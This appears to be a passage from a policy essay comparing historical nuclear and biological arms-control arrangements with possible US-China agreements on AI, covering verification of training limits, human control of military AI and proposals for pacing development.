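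The arrangement almost failed in its first week because Soviet tests had continued. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its promise, but he kept the suspension in place. The Soviet tests then stopped, and neither country tested for almost three years. If Eisenhower had strictly followed tit-for-tat, the moratorium would probably have ended that month.

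Neither side could be sure the other was complying. According to TIME, American scientists found that existing instruments could not reliably detect underground explosions below 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959, promising only to announce any new test beforehand (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). France, which had made no pledge, began testing a few weeks later.

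On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing and cited the French tests as a justification. The White House (1961) called this a danger to everyone on earth. The Soviet Union then exploded about 50 bombs in a few months, including the largest ever tested. Soviet engineers must have started preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready for atmospheric tests until the following April. According to TIME, Kennedy concluded that any future ban would need inspections for test preparations as well as for tests.

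A pause in training large AI models would have the same weakness. A company could spend the pause buying chips, collecting data and designing its next model, then start training as soon as the pause ended. A laboratory in a third country could also give either government a reason to resume, as France did.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons. He also removed similar weapons from ships. He invited Gorbachev to respond but didn't wait for him. Gorbachev announced comparable cuts eight days later.

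The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It completed the withdrawals in 1992 and the destruction in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992. Washington and Moscow had both feared that others could gain control of these weapons, and a treaty would almost certainly have come too late to prevent that.

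The pledges were politically binding but, in the words of Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, "non-verifiable". The two sides never agreed on a starting number of weapons. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, they declared only what proportion they would remove. Outside estimates of the Soviet total in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to almost 21,700. In 2018 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, which would leave 3,000 on the lowest estimate and about 5,400 on the highest.

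American doubts about Russia's compliance grew. The State Department once told Arms Control Today that Russia was keeping its pledges "for the most part". In 2005 it complained that Russia had not said what had happened to several types of weapon, and by 2020 it had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces. The two countries have not agreed on any further limits on these weapons. Even so, thousands of warheads left front-line bases and ships within about a year of the pledges.

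### Biological weapons, with and without a treaty

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for a Soviet response. He gave up little because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His decision helped negotiators complete the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

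The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

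Some Soviet officials apparently believed the United States was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence contributed to this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. Accusations continue, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a State Department finding that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to meet their commitments under the convention.

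Nixon renounced biological weapons without a treaty because he thought the United States was better off without them whatever Moscow did. The 1972 treaty banning them had no means of verification and did not restrain the Soviet Union. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs to wait for a treaty before adopting AI safeguards that likewise protect a country whatever its rival does.

### Lima and Shenzhen

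Both governments recorded in writing the 2024 Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is much broader, and Bessent's account is the only public evidence of it.

Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi first as requiring that humans be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as requiring that no "major military operation" begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If an officer launched 500 drones and an AI system then chose their targets, that would satisfy the second rule but not the first, because the officer started the operation but was not involved in deciding whom to kill. The two governments could also disagree about whether 500 drones make an operation "major".

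The Lima statement sets the kind of simple limit Schelling had in mind, because a country either uses a nuclear weapon or does not. The Shenzhen understanding depends on matters of degree, so it needs written definitions more than the Lima statement did.

Outsiders cannot verify either promise, since satellites cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order. The Lima promise still has the better chance of lasting, because no leader wants to lose control of nuclear weapons to software. But in conventional combat, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

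### Proposals to slow down together

Several recent proposals go further and would have both countries slow the development of their most advanced AI. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, warns of progress beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" but does not explain how governments should set the pace. It therefore contains no specific request of Beijing, though an international effort could hardly work without China.

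Amodei's September essay proposes combining a worldwide slowdown with continued chip controls. Beijing would have to remain short of computing power and also give up its chance of catching up by working faster. Admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, is a better first step because the company can start without China and Chinese laboratories could follow its example.

The Center for American Progress made five more modest proposals before the September talks.

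| Proposal | What it would ask of China | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Report its own serious accidents and answer American warnings | An incident channel agreed in September, with no published rules |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | Say in advance which dangers would come before growth | None published |
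| A regular working group on pacing | Explain how it tests and restricts its models | A dialogue with no published mandate to discuss pacing |
| Open publication of research on controlling AI | Let its laboratories share their methods with American rivals | No joint commitment announced |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control | Put Xi's name to a shared text | Separate accounts by each government |

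None of these would directly slow a Chinese laboratory, though the definition could commit Beijing to slowing one later. The Center also suggested opening the talks with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, where Chinese officials could ask questions. This is close to what Osgood had in mind, since it would be a friendly step that revealed something embarrassing but little that would help a competitor.

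The Center thinks the United States might benefit from publishing control research even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. It also claims that such research gives no country a lasting competitive advantage, which is doubtful because better-controlled agents have commercial value.

The leading American companies have endorsed pacing AI development, but only if others join. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist has called for coordination to slow development when necessary. Neither company has adopted a formal pause. Bessent rejected a pause, saying China would not join. Both the companies and the government are therefore waiting for assurance that their rivals will hold back too.

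### What could inspectors check today?

The largest AI training projects are the easiest to detect. Training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls, would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Those chips and their cooling would use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can find data centres of that size, and inspectors could compare their power use with what the operators had declared.

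Smaller projects are much easier to hide. The treaty proposed in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in a month using about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to know where most of the chips were. Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so a false declaration could leave out enough for hundreds of such projects.

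Finding the chips does not show what they are used for, because a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

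Governments can already check some claims about safety testing, because anyone with access to a released model can repeat a test and compare the results. Checking an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and even then the developer could show inspectors a different version from the one it uses. No current method can reliably find a stolen copy of a model running on a few chips, or show that researchers have not discovered a cheaper way to train a model.

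### When one side misreads the other

Restraint without inspections depends on each side interpreting the other's behaviour correctly. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon in the Arctic. Bunn and Holloway report that the event was apparently an earthquake under the sea floor, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. AI has no equivalent of the worldwide network of seismometers that helped identify it.

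Strict tit-for-tat handles such mistakes badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government reviews the other's behaviour every month and has a 5% chance of mistaking restraint for cheating. On average, one of them will wrongly retaliate after about ten months. The other will retaliate the next month, and they will alternate until a second mistake leads both to break the limit in the same month. Because each only copies what it sees, neither will then stop. Restraint would end for good after about 30 months on average, even though neither government wanted it to.

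If each country waited for two suspicious months in a row before retaliating, the first wrongful retaliation would come after about 17 years on average. But one country could then break the limit every other month without punishment. A government would not accept that if it thought a short lead in AI could be decisive. Asking for an explanation before retaliating would be safer, and the governments could use the new incident channel to do it.

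*Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of historical arms races, lists four sources of uncertainty that complicate such efforts: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and lack of control. All four could arise with AI. A government might falsely claim that its laboratories had stopped a training run. It might not know how many chips its rival had rented abroad, or might mistake a new data centre for a secret training project. A company might also break a limit its government meant to keep.

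A rival may also dismiss a real concession. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million people. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda and did not reciprocate, partly because Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles at the same time. He abandoned further cuts in 1961. Trump's talk of winning the AI race could make Beijing just as sceptical of an American safety measure.

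### Which form suits which threat?

Parallel rules work best for preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, since each government can test the other's released models. Screening DNA orders also suits this approach, because it gives a country some protection whatever its rival does. In the Brookings collection, Qi recommends starting with such small parallel measures because officials learn to trust a procedure by using it repeatedly. The two governments would still benefit from a short written list of what models should refuse, since they might otherwise guard against different dangers.

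Warnings about runaway AI agents need a detailed written procedure, because officials in an emergency cannot stop to work out what an informal understanding meant. The procedure does not have to be a treaty, since neither government gives up much by sending a warning. Safety practices inside laboratories are harder to observe, so each side would need outside evaluators whom the other trusted.

Whether reciprocal restraint or a formal agreement would better limit the spread of dangerous models depends on how the models spread. Open release is public, so each government could ban the release of models with expert virology skills for as long as the other did. But retaliation cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the two sides would need to agree in writing beforehand on a test for those skills and on who would run it. A register of chips would require formal inspection rights,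 because neither government would believe the other's figures.

A joint slowdown would need a verified treaty, or something very close to one, because both countries would be strongly tempted to continue in secret. The tools for verifying a slowdown are not ready, and neither government has agreed to slow down. The two governments could still begin with a reversible step, such as notifying each other before starting training runs that use more than 10²⁶ operations. Either could go first and stop if the other did not follow, though its companies would have to reveal some of their plans.
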